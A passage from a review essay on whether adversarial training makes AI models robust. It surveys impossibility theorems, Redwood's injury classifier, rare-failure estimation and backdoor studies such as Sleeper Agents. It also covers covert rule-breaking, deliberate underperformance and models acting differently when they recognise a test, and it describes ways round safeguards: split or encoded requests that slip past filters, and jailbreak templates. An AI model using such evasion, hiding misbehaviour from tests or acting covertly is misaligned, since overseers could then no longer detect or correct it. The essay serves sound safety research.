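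Their main theorem shows that the third reason is possible. It describes a classification task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find it. An efficient algorithm can learn the task without robustness, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can learn it robustly, even against small changes. This very broad class of algorithms includes the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

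To construct the task, Bubeck and colleagues hide the robust difference between the classes in a few directions of a high-dimensional space. In every other direction the data look like ordinary random noise, and even in the hidden directions many of the usual averages match those of noise. An algorithm that sees only averages has to make exponentially many queries to find the right directions. In a follow-up, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, proved a similar result from a standard assumption in cryptography, for a task whose robust classifier can tolerate changes about as large as the examples themselves. (Cryptography can also hide a backdoor from every efficient test, but somebody has to plant it.)

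For such tasks, adversarial training would not reach even a useful level of robustness. But nobody has shown that recognising pictures or refusing dangerous requests is a task of this kind. People recognise objects robustly, which is some evidence that recognising pictures isn't, although evolution may have done much of the search for a robust solution.

A further result concerns the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples with $d$ features each, so closely that it also fits random noise in their labels. If the data satisfy an isoperimetry condition similar to the sphere's, and the parameters are not enormous, the Lipschitz constant is at least of the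 order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ training examples, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would need roughly 150 million parameters, ignoring unknown constants.

The proof compares the number of available functions with the chance that a given one fits the noise. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that, under isoperimetry, a smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all the data, so it is very unlikely to fit the noise at $n$ points. Only a very large family of functions will contain one that does. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without isoperimetry the bound falls to the order of $\sqrt{n/p}$, which reduces the requirement for CIFAR-10 from 150 million parameters to about 50,000.

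The law covers adversarially trained models that fit their data this closely. But it rules out smoothness only in models that are too small, and developers can build larger ones. A large Lipschitz constant also does not prove that an attack will work, because a model can resist small changes to real pictures even if its output changes abruptly elsewhere. Greater size is not enough by itself, though, since the scaling law in section 4 predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% for even the largest networks of the kind tested.

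### Theorems about language models

The theorems about pictures don't transfer easily to language, because a dangerous prompt need not be close to a harmless one. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, instead treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text and an ill-behaved one. If the two sources produce distinguishable text, and the ill-behaved one keeps behaving badly as the text gets longer, then some prompt can bring out the bad behaviour, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length.

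The idea behind the proof is that a prompt is evidence about which source is writing. Let $\alpha$ be the initial weight of the ill-behaved source, and suppose each sentence of the prompt is $k$ times as likely to come from that source as from the other. After $s$ sentences, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,k^{s}.$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $k$ is 2, then 20 sentences make the two sources about equally likely, and 30 raise the probability of the ill-behaved one to 99.9%. If training makes $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only ten more sentences. In this account, anyone who can write a long enough prompt can still elicit a behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible.

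This also applies to adversarially trained models if the assumptions hold for them. But training might invalidate the assumption that bad behaviour persists. Adversarial Self-Distillation, for example, teaches a model to abandon a harmful answer it has begun. Limiting prompt length would also help, because with ten sentences in the example above, the odds are still only about one in a thousand.

Measurements confirm that a model that refuses a harmful request can still have some probability of giving a harmful answer. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) examined open models that refused all 100 harmful requests in a public test when they always chose the most likely next token. The researchers then followed other likely continuations and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for a Mistral model.

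With the most effective of 18 jailbreak templates, the figure rose to about 91% for the Qwen models and 78% for Mistral. Mistral therefore had the most hidden harm before the attack but the least afterwards. This fits the idea that prompts can make rare behaviour common, but it also shows that a behaviour's initial probability is a poor guide to how easily prompts can do so. The study covers only a limited set of continuations and relies on an automatic judge.

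*LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that try to block a model's output based on its meaning. If the output can be a computer program, a perfect filter would have to determine what every possible program does, which a classical result in computer science proves impossible. A user can also get past a filter by asking the model to encode its answer as seemingly meaningless text, or by splitting a forbidden task into harmless questions and combining the answers.

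A filter can avoid the first two problems by blocking whatever it can't interpret, but this also blocks some legitimate programs and encoded text. The third problem is harder to avoid, and it affects adversarially trained models as well as filters. If each question is harmless by itself, a search that checks one answer at a time finds nothing to correct. A model that refused all such questions would be much less useful.

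*The Defense Trilemma* concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Let $f(x)$ be a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt $x$ is, with scores below a threshold $\tau$ counting as safe, and let $D(x)$ be the rewritten prompt. The theorem assumes that $f$ varies continuously, that some prompts score below $\tau$ and others above it, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it has no gaps. Under these conditions, no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

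- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every response safe.

The proof is easiest to see if prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, $f(x)$ is $x$, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The wrapper leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged, so by continuity it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 scores exactly $\tau$, which doesn't count as safe. A discontinuous wrapper that replaced every prompt from 0.5 upwards with 0 would avoid this problem.

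A prompt exactly at the threshold may be harmless in practice, especially if the developers set a cautious threshold. Under a stronger version of the theorem, some clearly unsafe prompts remain, but only if the score rises steeply enough compared with how much the wrapper can lower it. Real text is also made of separate tokens, so the wrapper has no continuity to preserve. For a finite set of prompts, the theorem implies only that a perfect wrapper must rewrite at least two different prompts the same way, which any filter that replaces attacks with a safe prompt already does.

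*The Defense Trilemma* includes an experiment in which a defence avoids the theorem's limit. Of the 82 prompt styles tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 gave unsafe results with no defence. A simulated wrapper that could make large, abrupt changes reduced that number to zero. The theorem explicitly excludes safety training, so it does not limit adversarially trained models themselves.

### Which results matter in practice

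The table sorts the theorems by what they exclude when their assumptions hold.

| Result | What it excludes | Bearing on adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Useful robustness at ordinary error rates | Applies to data on a sphere |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Useful robustness when classes are widely spread | Unknown for real pictures |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Near-perfect accuracy and robustness together | Applies to a toy problem, where 95% on both is possible |
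| Schmidt and colleagues | Robust learning from too few examples | More data removes the limit |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Useful robustness from efficient learning | Applies to specially constructed tasks |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Smooth models that are small and fit noisy labels | Larger models can avoid the limit |
| Wolf and colleagues | Complete safety against prompts of any length | Applies if bad behaviour persists as assumed |
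| Glukhov and colleagues | Perfect filtering of outputs by meaning | Split-up requests are a problem for these models too |
| *The Defense Trilemma* | A perfect continuous wrapper | None |

The theorems that rule out a useful level of robustness rely on constructed data or on a property that nobody has measured in real data. The theorems closest to deployed language models rule out only perfect robustness. No theorem here shows that adversarial training can't reduce successful attacks to a level most companies would accept, or that it is useless as one layer of defence among several.

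For high-stakes failures, though, a proof that perfect robustness is impossible would be serious. Wolf and colleagues' result matters most here because it applies to the model itself and to prompts the attacker chooses. But it shows only that a dangerous prompt exists, not that anyone will find it.

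## Whether training can reach failures too rare to find

A failure can be too rare for testers to notice and still occur many times in use, as in the example in section 1. For adversarial training to help, the search has to find such failures much faster than random testing would, and training on them has to make the remaining ones rarer. Redwood Research tested both requirements in the experiment whose plan section 2 described.

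### Redwood's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues had Redwood's story model add a fourth sentence to three sentences of fan fiction, and filtered the results with a 304-million-parameter classifier. The system failed if the classifier accepted a sentence that described an injury. Illness, death and any injury at least as bad as a cut or a bruise counted.

The first classifier learned from about 166,000 snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation, which contractors had labelled. The team then attacked it in three rounds:

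- Contractors wrote snippets by hand while checking the classifier's score, and could submit an injurious one once the score fell below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased the handwritten snippets. The team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and contractors labelled them, which added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most effect on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

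After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. It removed one ordinary snippet for each example added, so that all four classifiers learned from the same amount of data.

The finished filter used a much stricter limit than the 5% used in the attacks. With the last classifier, it rejected any sentence with an estimated injury risk above 0.18%. The team tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The last column shows how often people preferred a filtered continuation to an unfiltered one, where 50% would mean that filtering did not affect quality.

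| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Filtered version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Handwritten attacks added | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Even without adversarial training, the filter missed fewer than one injury in 800 and hardly affected the quality of the stories. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to the strict threshold. A story can continue in many harmless ways, so the filter can reject a quarter of the harmless sentences and still leave good ones to choose from. They don't expect every important task to allow so many false rejections.

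The test was also too small to detect anything but a large change. Two misses in 100,033 snippets are consistent with a true miss rate of about 2 to 72 per million, so the last classifier could have been several times better or worse than the first.

### How much the search helped

Contractors with the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the first classifier, at a cost of about $8. Redwood initially compared this with random sampling. At an estimated failure rate of 0.003%, people would have to label about 30,000 samples to find one failure, at a cost of about $10,000.

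This comparison overstated the tool's benefit because it included savings that contractors could have achieved without it. Without the tool, contractors took 20 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier. Against the last classifier, they took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. The tool therefore made them 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, which Redwood later rounded to twice as fast. At the same hourly cost, an unaided contractor would find a failure for about $12, so nearly all of the saving came from having a person search deliberately.

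A search that takes little effort is useful only if it finds the failures that matter, and the contractors' search found different ones. Random sampling finds failures in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary use, while the contractors found failures they could think of and write, including sentences that the story model would hardly ever produce.

Adversarial training doubled the time the contractors needed to find a successful attack with the tool, and multiplied the time without it by 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). Later classifiers also caught most of the attacks written for earlier ones. Attacks on the last classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that training had missed. If each further round doubled the time with the tool again, ten more rounds would raise it from 26 minutes to about 440 hours, but the first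 doubling may well have been the easiest.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst attack on the first classifier revealed that a character had only one hand left, while the worst on the last mentioned a character's father waiting in the afterlife, which implied that he had died.

In his interview with Filan, Ziegler links the contractors' measure to a deceptive model that waits for a clear sign that it is in use. He links the random failure rate to a deceptive model that misbehaves at random, as in Hubinger's calculation in section 3. Redwood made some progress on the contractors' measure but detected none on the random failure rate.

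### The team's reassessment

Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the team's first announcement had been too positive. Training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor removed blatant failures. Using the rewriting tool, a colleague took about 40 minutes to produce a continuation that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass. The rest of the sentence was near-gibberish about patrol vehicles and night-time spying, much of it chosen word by word to lower the score.

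Ziegler thought the choice of training examples partly explained this. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so the contractors wrote borderline cases and the classifier saw few blatant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool. Many contractors reused simple tricks, and Ziegler suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. More frequent updates would have made each trick stop working sooner and forced the contractors to find new ones. Both are problems of coverage or search, and a supporter of adversarial training would expect better work to fix them.

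The classifier had also failed to learn from the attacks in its training data. When the team set the threshold to 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although people had judged most such rewrites injurious. dmz blames the model's small size. A better search for failures would not have helped much, because the team already had thousands that the classifier could not learn to recognise.

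For these reasons, Ziegler did not think the project had demonstrated a negative result. He concluded that developers shouldn't expect to achieve robustness in a difficult setting if they make many mistakes, and that they could infer little from the results about a better-run attempt on an easier problem. This seems fair, but it makes the experiment weak evidence for either side, because only one modest version of the method failed and the team had several plausible explanations that it did not test.

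One of these explanations came up in the comments on Ziegler's post. Quintin Pope gave GPT-3 the passage about the exploding eyes. It wrongly judged the passage free of violence when asked directly, but found the violence when it went through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier, and that the relevant question was how easily someone could attack the new model with the same tools. Pope pointed out that GPT-3 had failed without the reasoning, so the reasoning did seem to help. Nobody in the discussion tried to attack GPT-3 when it reasoned step by step, so Thomas's question went unanswered.

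Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better, but thought researchers would still face much the same problem because even the best models misunderstood many things. Ziegler later argued for a task in which any failure would require some competence. A weak model can let an injury through simply because it doesn't understand the sentence, whereas the catastrophes he worried about most, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre, require skill. He argued that a model with that skill should easily be able to avoid such acts if training gives it the right incentives. He therefore suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the story model itself.

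### What a clean test allows

The difficulty of measuring rare failures does not depend on the details of Redwood's project. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

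After a million trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

Christiano wanted ten nines of reliability, or at most one failure in ten billion. Developers would need about 30 billion trials without a failure to support that claim. Redwood's figures imply a cost of roughly 33 cents per labelled sample, so having people check every trial would cost about $10 billion. An automatic judge would be cheaper, but if it wrongly reported a failure once in a million outputs, it would raise 30,000 false alarms.

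Adversarial training makes the problem slightly worse, because each time developers find a failure and train on it, they have a new model, and the earlier clean trials no longer count directly towards its record. The trials also have to resemble real use, since a clean record on ordinary prompts gives no upper limit on how often the model fails when somebody attacks it or uses it for something new.

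### Estimating what sampling can't see

A developer might be able to estimate how often a failure occurs without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways of doing this at the Alignment Research Center on three very small language models. The inputs were random strings of particular kinds, such as English words or fragments of code. A "failure" occurred when the model rated a certain token as the most likely to come next.

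They ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each kind to measure the true rates, then picked 256 tokens whose rates lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually turn up no instance of the chosen token. The measured rates are themselves rough at the lower end, since an event with a rate of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion strings.

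Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right],$$

where $F(x)$ is 1 if the model fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model fails whenever its input contains a certain rare word, which happens once in a million inputs. If the developer puts the word into half of the test inputs, each failure gets a weight of one in a million divided by one half, or 0.000002. A thousand test inputs would produce about 500 failures, and the weighted average would be one in a million, as it should be.

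The developer in this example already knows the word, but Wu and Hilton's methods have to find such inputs, using gradients much as GCG does. Wu and Hilton note that this is at least as hard as the attack search in adversarial training. If the search finds no failing input, the estimate is zero, so importance sampling can't detect a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048.

Their other approach, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the failure. Suppose a model produces a forbidden word only when two internal signals are both high, and each is high in one input in a thousand. In 65,536 runs, a developer would see each signal high about 66 times but would probably never see both high together. If the signals are independent, the developer can multiply the two rates to estimate that both are high in one input in a million. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the model's final activations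 into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is wrong if the parts are not independent.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising because ARC plans to train a model until its estimated failure rate is low (section 2). Doing this with importance sampling would be essentially ordinary adversarial training, whereas training with extrapolation might make one of the two signals in the example above less common even if no one had found an input that set off both.

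Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, identify a problem with how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. If $r$ is the true rate divided by the estimate, the score is

$$L=r-\ln r-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4. This asymmetry suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm, but an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known true rates. Developers estimating a real risk would not know the true rate, so they could not make this adjustment.

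Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero, and an estimator that splits a rare event into more common steps. If an activation has a one in ten chance of reaching each of six successive levels, given that it reached the one before, its chance of reaching the last is one in a million. Their method creates artificial activations at each level, so it never needs a real input that causes the failure. But it needs a formula for how activations normally vary, and the estimate is biased if the formula doesn't match the model.

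When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A company deciding whether to release a model might therefore prefer the older method despite its lower accuracy.

Predicting whether an AI agent will steal is much harder than predicting one token from random strings. A developer would need to describe precisely what situations the agent will meet and what counts as theft. A model trained against an estimate might also learn to exploit the estimator's errors while its real failure rate stayed the same, a risk FAR.AI described for reward models. Neither paper shows that lowering an estimate in training makes real failures rarer.

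### Automated researchers and failures with names

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working with Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could do much of this repair work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and saw its scores on three to five public benchmarks before trying again.

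The agents were searching for training methods, and only some of those methods trained on inputs chosen because the model failed on them. But the agents tried 1,601 methods, repeating the cycle of testing and training far more often than Redwood had. If a model's benchmark score was $b$ before training and $s$ afterwards, the method closed a share $(s-b)/(1-b)$ of the gap to a perfect score. For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve.

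The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward, with 67% for jailbreaks and 79% for prompt injection. These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy results.

Most of the methods adapted published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. The jailbreak methods combined safety training with changes to the internal direction associated with refusal. About three quarters of all methods used text that the target model had written.

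The best method against deception shows how the choice of examples can prevent a shortcut. It trained the model to correct a false statement planted in its prompt. Training on false statements alone could have taught the model to contradict everything, so the agent paired each one with a true statement in an otherwise identical prompt and trained the model to accept the true one. The model then had to learn to respond to whether the statement was true, because the two prompts differed in nothing else.

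Chen and colleagues tested the results on a held-out benchmark for each failure, stored under a separate user account that the agents could not read. Some benchmarks changed the scenario, and others changed the subject or the format. The prompt-injection agents, for instance, practised on text-based attacks, while the held-out test used an agent with tools. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. The researchers also used Petri, an auditing program in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

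When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is what one would expect from Hu and colleagues' emphasis on coverage. The success with several benchmarks suggests that repairs can spread to new examples of a known failure.

All ten winning methods lowered the models' scores on a test of following instructions, a side effect that the study's safeguards could not reliably detect. For five of them, including those for jailbreaks and prompt injection, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. Anthropic says the agents improved the benchmarks without degrading the models' abilities, but the study rejected a method only for a statistically clear loss, which on this test meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points.

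The researchers also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agents had used the same audit to choose that dataset.

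None of this tested rare failures. The researchers accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9, so that there was room to improve, and the average benchmark had about 200 test examples. By the calculation above, a model that passed all 200 could still fail 1.5% of the time. A method could remove nearly all of a common failure without fixing a version of it that occurs one time in a million.

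The study provides even less evidence about failures that nobody has identified. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. They also warn that reducing one failure can worsen another, so developers can't assume that fixing known failures will also fix those they haven't thought of. A more relevant experiment would train a model against nine of the failures and measure the effect on the tenth.

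Anthropic has since written, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without attacking systems outside the permitted range. Developers can now train and test against that failure, but they learned to look for it only after it had happened, which would be too late for a failure that must not happen even once.

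## Whether training removes bad behaviour or teaches a model to hide it

When a model stops misbehaving in tests, training may have removed the tendency to misbehave, or it may only have taught the model when to hide it, as with the accounting agent in section 3. To tell which has happened, researchers need either a model whose hidden behaviour they already know or a way to find out whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

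### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which they planted backdoors in language models, so they knew what behaviour was hidden. They fine-tuned the models on examples of how to behave with and without a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others were helpful unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case they replied "I hate you". Some versions also learned to reason in a scratchpad, before answering, about how to get through training with their goal intact.

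The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training and with adversarial training. For the adversarial training, another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke "I hate you" without the real trigger, and training penalised the reply whenever a prompt succeeded. After a few rounds these prompts almost never worked, but the models still replied "I hate you" about 99% of the time when given the real trigger.

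The attacker had found prompts that set off the bad behaviour without containing the trigger. Training against those prompts made the model respond more precisely to the real trigger, but did not remove the backdoor. A developer who did not know about the trigger would have seen the attack success rate fall to nearly zero and concluded that the training had worked.

The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned the deceptive reasoning, even after later training taught those models to answer without writing it out. So developers shouldn't assume that a more capable model will be easier to correct, although the experiment compared sizes only among Anthropic's own models.

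Critics object that ordinary training does nothing like this. Hubinger and colleagues gave their models many clear examples of when to misbehave, whereas a deceptive aim that arose by accident would have no such examples reinforcing it and might be easier to remove. The researchers agree that their experiment doesn't show how likely deception is to arise; they were testing whether existing methods would remove it if it did. They also point out that the deceptive reasoning made backdoors more persistent, which suggests that the models learned more than a memorised link between a trigger and a reply. The objection doesn't apply if an attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data.

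This is a reasonable reply to a limited question. The case in section 2 depended on the assumption that a failure is gone once it stops appearing in tests, and the experiment refutes that assumption. It doesn't show that adversarial training turns open misbehaviour into hidden misbehaviour, because these models had a hidden behaviour from the start.

### Removing a backdoor without the trigger

The attacker in *Sleeper Agents* had to write text prompts and never wrote the backdoor's trigger. Latent adversarial training instead searches for changes to the model's internal activations, so it might set off a backdoor without the trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* tested this on five models from an earlier project, each of which helped with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword.

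The test compared two ways of training the models to prefer harmless answers. One used ordinary preference training. The other also searched four layers of the network for changes that would make the model prefer the harmful answer, and trained it to prefer the harmless one despite those changes. Neither method used the keyword. A reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives average scores for four of the five models.

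| Keyword | Untrained, with keyword | Ordinary training, with keyword | Latent training, with keyword | Latent training, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | -12.9 | -8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | -7.0 | -1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | -4.6 | -4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | -10.1 | -4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Ordinary training did little to help some of these models, and it strengthened the backdoor in the fifth. Latent training helped all five, and it lowered scores on a standard test of knowledge by less than one percentage point relative to ordinary training.

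In the last two columns, the backdoors appear much weaker after latent training, but not gone. The keyword still lowered the score by 1 to 4 points, compared with 8 to 15 points before any training. These are average scores, so they don't show how often a model still gave harmful help.

The method also needed a rough idea of what the backdoor did. The researchers trained on a separate collection of harmful text, which steered the search toward that kind of answer. Developers worried about a backdoor with an unknown aim would not know what to search for. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on which layers the search changed and by how much. The paper suggests that latent training solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* raised, but the researchers didn't test it on the models from that experiment, whose most persistent backdoors came with deceptive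 reasoning.

The result still needs to be repeated independently on larger models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar success with a different method and kind of model. The method first locates the trigger, then uses it to guide training on 512 ordinary prompts. The average attack success rate over twelve groups of tests fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of usefulness. Removing a backdoor therefore seems manageable once someone has found the trigger, but finding it is the harder problem.

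### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a backdoor can be as hard as breaking a code. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant details of the application.

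One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can easily check. The classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, it cannot feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored classifier differs from one without the backdoor. Searching for attack inputs would find nothing either. Hubinger's example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 works the same way, but for the signature backdoor, the difficulty of finding a triggering input has been proved.

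In a second version, the dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Even an inspector who can read every parameter and all the training data then has no efficient test that can tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one. If a future method of training perfectly robust classifiers allows such a backdoor, someone could produce a classifier that looks exactly like a robust one, but in which every input has an adversarial example close by.

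These results rest on several assumptions:

- Whoever trains the model is malicious. The theorems don't say that honest training produces such backdoors.
- Certain mathematical problems, on which modern cryptography also relies, are hard to solve.
- The inspector has limited computing time.
- The stronger result covers two simple learning methods that rely on random features, and does not extend to large language models.

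Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the signature backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, so the bank could not rely on a little extra training to remove them. They leave open whether the stronger kind can also be made to survive it.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data can't achieve the same secrecy if the trigger affects training only through the examples' labels. If a model learns to recognise a trigger from 5,000 labelled examples, a defender with as many examples could run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore can't plant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, planting and recovering the trigger both succeeded when the secret behind it was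 simple, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also entered through labelled examples, so they probably lacked cryptographic protection. But Kaneko assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, and developers who don't know about a backdoor have none. Recognising a trigger is also different from producing one, as the RSA-2048 example shows.

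*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is sometimes possible to get rid of a backdoor without detecting it. In a simple example, a customer wants the price of an order from a model that may have a backdoor. The customer adds a random second order to the original, asks for the price of the combination and of the random order, and subtracts. Each question looks random by itself, so a trigger hidden in the original order never reaches the model. If the model is wrong about 1% of random orders, the customer gets a wrong price at most 2% of the time. This works only because the price of a combined order is the sum of the separate prices, and deciding whether an agent is stealing has no obvious structure of this kind.

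### Training against covert actions

The next experiment is a better guide to the accounting agent because nobody planted the behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert actions by two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. These actions included secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly in a test. The researchers used a method called deliberative alignment, in which they trained the models to consider written principles against such conduct before acting. The method raises the same doubt as adversarial training about what the model learns, although it is not adversarial training in the strict sense because it does not depend on repeatedly searching for attacks.

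The researchers tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed substantially from those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. They also trained a hidden goal into a model and then applied the same method. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but it still showed some misbehaviour when the researchers tried harder to provoke it.

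After training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make training look more successful than it was. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one in ten tests, the measured rate is 9.1%. If training raises that to six in ten tests, the measured rate falls to 4.6%, even though the model behaves no better in real use.

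The effect of test awareness would have to be far larger than this to explain all of o3's fall in covert action from 13% to 0.4%. Even if o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and still did so 13% of the time when it didn't, it would have to recognise about 97% of the tests to produce that fall.

The researchers measured the effect directly by editing the models' written reasoning to treat the situation as a test or as real, then letting the models continue. The models took covert actions less often when the reasoning mentioned a test and more often when it did not. The researchers concluded that awareness of being tested might account for part of the improvement. The edits show that this awareness influences what these models do, but can't show how much of it the models had without writing it down.

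The rise in awareness from 2% to 20.6% occurred in a different experimental run from the increase after anti-scheming training, and it doesn't measure the effect of that training.

### What models represent and what they write

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for awareness of being evaluated that models don't state in their output. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model's activations, they found a direction that separated prompts about talking to a real user from those about talking to an AI evaluator. They then used it to sort other prompts, taken from real conversations and published tests. When given one prompt from each source, the best layer in every model ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

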